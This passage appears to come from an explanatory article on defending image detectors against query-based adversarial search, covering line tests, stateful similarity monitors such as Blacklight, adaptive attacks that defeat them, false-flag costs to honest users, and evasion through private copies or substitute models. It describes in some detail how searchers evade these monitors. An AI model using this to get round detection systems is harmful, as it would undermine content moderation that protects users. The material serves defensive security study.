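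The line test needs very few queries because three unrelated pictures with thousands of features almost never fall on a straight line. In a simulation with 20,000 features, three queries gave a miss rate of about 10⁻⁵⁰ at a false alarm rate of about 10⁻²⁰. These rates rely on a simplified statistical model of pictures and are too small to check by counting errors.

Probing queries might be mixed with ordinary ones, either because the searcher hides them there or because honest users are querying the detector at the same time. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2015) studied this problem for the boundary test in *On the effectiveness of meta-detection for countering oracle attacks in watermarking*, then for the line test in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*. Checking every group of queries that might form a line is impractical. They estimate that checking a batch of only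 50 queries could take almost 900 years at a million calculations a second.

One shortcut for detecting queries that lie on a line is to check the batch's covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of queries varies together. Each eigenvalue of the matrix measures how much the batch varies in one direction. If the queries are unrelated, each adds a new direction to the batch. But a query halfway between two others adds almost nothing new, which makes the smallest eigenvalue unusually small. In simulations with 400 features, this and similar tests could detect three queries on a line among 297 ordinary ones.

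If the batch is very large, a search may finish before the test runs, but a small batch may contain too few of the searcher's queries to reveal a line. If the owner tests separate batches of 300, a searcher who puts only two useful queries in each would need 150,000 queries to get 1,000 useful ones in. The test would not catch an attack that didn't search along lines, though Tondi and colleagues say that virtually all attacks of this kind do.

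### Looking for similar queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed defending image classifiers by keeping a history of each account's queries and banning the account if they were too similar. Because each account's history was separate, a banned searcher could continue from a new account.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, solved this by comparing each query with recent queries from all accounts. Blacklight makes a fingerprint of each picture as follows:

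1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Put the values in a single row and take every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for some kinds of picture.
3. Turn each run into a number with a hash function and a secret random value, called a salt.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.

Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of the 50 numbers in its fingerprint match those of an earlier picture. A small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 overlapping runs of 20 values, and changing one value affects at most 20 of them, so two nearly identical pictures have nearly identical fingerprints.

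Blacklight detected every attack in tests of five attacks on four classifiers. It usually needed two to seven queries to detect an attack, although it needed 19 to 48 on average for one slow attack. When it rejected every query it detected, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures. Deleting the fingerprints once a day keeps the store small. A searcher who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next deletion would need about three years to complete the fastest attack. Li and colleagues extended the method to text classification in 2022.

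Searchers who adapt to the monitoring can do much better. Rejections and bans reveal something about what the monitor treats as similar. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks adapted to four such systems, including Blacklight. The best adapted attacks raised the success rate from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets. Several changes to the monitors didn't stop the attacks.

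A stricter monitor would catch more attacks but also reject more legitimate queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of these monitors and analyses how the tradeoff affects an attack's progress.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a two-stage monitor meant to improve both rates. The first stage shifts the pixel values by a secret salt and rounds some up at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out how different two queries must be to escape notice. It also counts more pictures as similar than Blacklight does. The second stage checks whether the classifier's scores for a series of similar pictures depend on earlier scores. They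 usually do in a search, because each query builds on previous answers. Frames from a security camera may look just as similar, but their scores should show no such pattern.

The table shows average results over five attacks. The tuned version of Blacklight has settings chosen to maximise its overall accuracy.

| Monitor | Attack queries detected, CIFAR-10 | Honest queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries detected, ImageNet | Honest queries flagged, ImageNet |
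|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's false alarm rate was hundreds of times higher than in its developers' tests because 2,000 of the 7,000 non-attack pictures were camera stills. In a separate test of 100 series of stills, Blacklight flagged all 100 on the CIFAR-10 system and 96 on the ImageNet system, while the two-stage monitor flagged none on either.

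It is less clear how well the new monitor resists adapted attacks. Lee and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind Feng and colleagues had developed, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But against ordinary Blacklight, the same attacks also failed on every CIFAR-10 picture and succeeded on only 35% and 55% of ImageNet pictures. Feng and colleagues had reached success rates of almost 100% against such monitors, so these versions of the attacks may have been weak. They also weren't designed to get around the second stage.

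Monitoring queries for similarity doesn't detect a blind search. Pictures generated by coin tosses to test the square detector needn't resemble each other, so a searcher could submit thousands without any two being similar enough to flag.

### The cost to honest users

Limits on flagged queries also affect people who aren't probing the detector. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of honest posts and the site closes an account after ten flags. A user who posts ten times a day will get an average of 3.65 false flags a year. If the errors are independent, about 4,400 of every million such users will reach ten flags within a year.

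Counting only flags from the last 30 days would reduce this almost to zero if false flags were independent. They probably wouldn't be for someone who often posts the same kind of picture. If that kind falls into a blind spot and the detector wrongly flags 5% of this user's posts, ten posts a day will bring ten flags in about 20 days. The 30-day window would also let a patient searcher trigger nine flags every 30 days without losing the account, so a single account could reach the 79 flags in the RayS example in about nine months.

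Suspensions also make false alarms more useful to an attacker. As with Apple's photo scanner, someone could use harmless-looking pictures to get a victim's account flagged. Human review before closing an account would catch many of these cases, but it takes time and money.

A single alert from a monitor is weak evidence of a search, because searches are rare. Suppose a site receives a million honest queries a day and ten from searchers, and its monitor catches all ten. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, there will be 1,000 false alerts, so only about 1% of alerts will be correct. With a rate of 6%, about 1 alert in 6,000 will be correct. If the site closed accounts after a single alert, almost all the users it punished would be honest.

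Li and colleagues chose to reject suspicious queries instead of banning accounts partly because a wrongly rejected user loses only one answer and can keep using the service. Even so, some honest users could get repeated rejections. Blacklight compares pictures across all accounts, so if many people upload the same popular picture, it would presumably reject every copy after the first until the next daily deletion of its stored records.

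### Private copies and substitutes

All these limits fail if the searcher can run a copy of the detector in private. The owner can't count queries, spot suspicious patterns or close accounts, and may see only the finished input. This happened with NeuralHash, and it can happen with any detector that customers run on their own devices, unless the device limits the number of tries.

A searcher may not need to steal a copy of the detector. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of explicit images whose provider charges the same for every query and does not penalize customers for flagged ones, because it expects them to submit explicit images. If a social network used that detector with the same settings, a searcher could buy access, run the search without risking an account on the network, and upload only the result.

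A searcher who lacks an exact copy of the detector can search against a similar one. The real detector flags nothing during this search, but the method is less reliable because changes that fool one detector usually fail on another, as with the detectors of manipulated faces. Training a classifier on altered pictures made with other models can also make it harder to fool this way. Since a monitor on the real detector misses these searches, Chen, Carlini and Wagner combined theirs with defences against substitutes, and Li and colleagues say that Blacklight can be combined with them too.

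A searcher can make a substitute more like the real detector by training it on the detector's outputs. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this would require labels for both flagged and unflagged inputs, so the searcher would again have to submit inputs that get flagged. They did not measure how many flagged inputs this would take. However, the training inputs don't have to resemble each other or lie on a line, so they could be much harder for a monitor to spot than a direct search. Once the substitute is good enough, the searcher can run as many private searches on it as they like.
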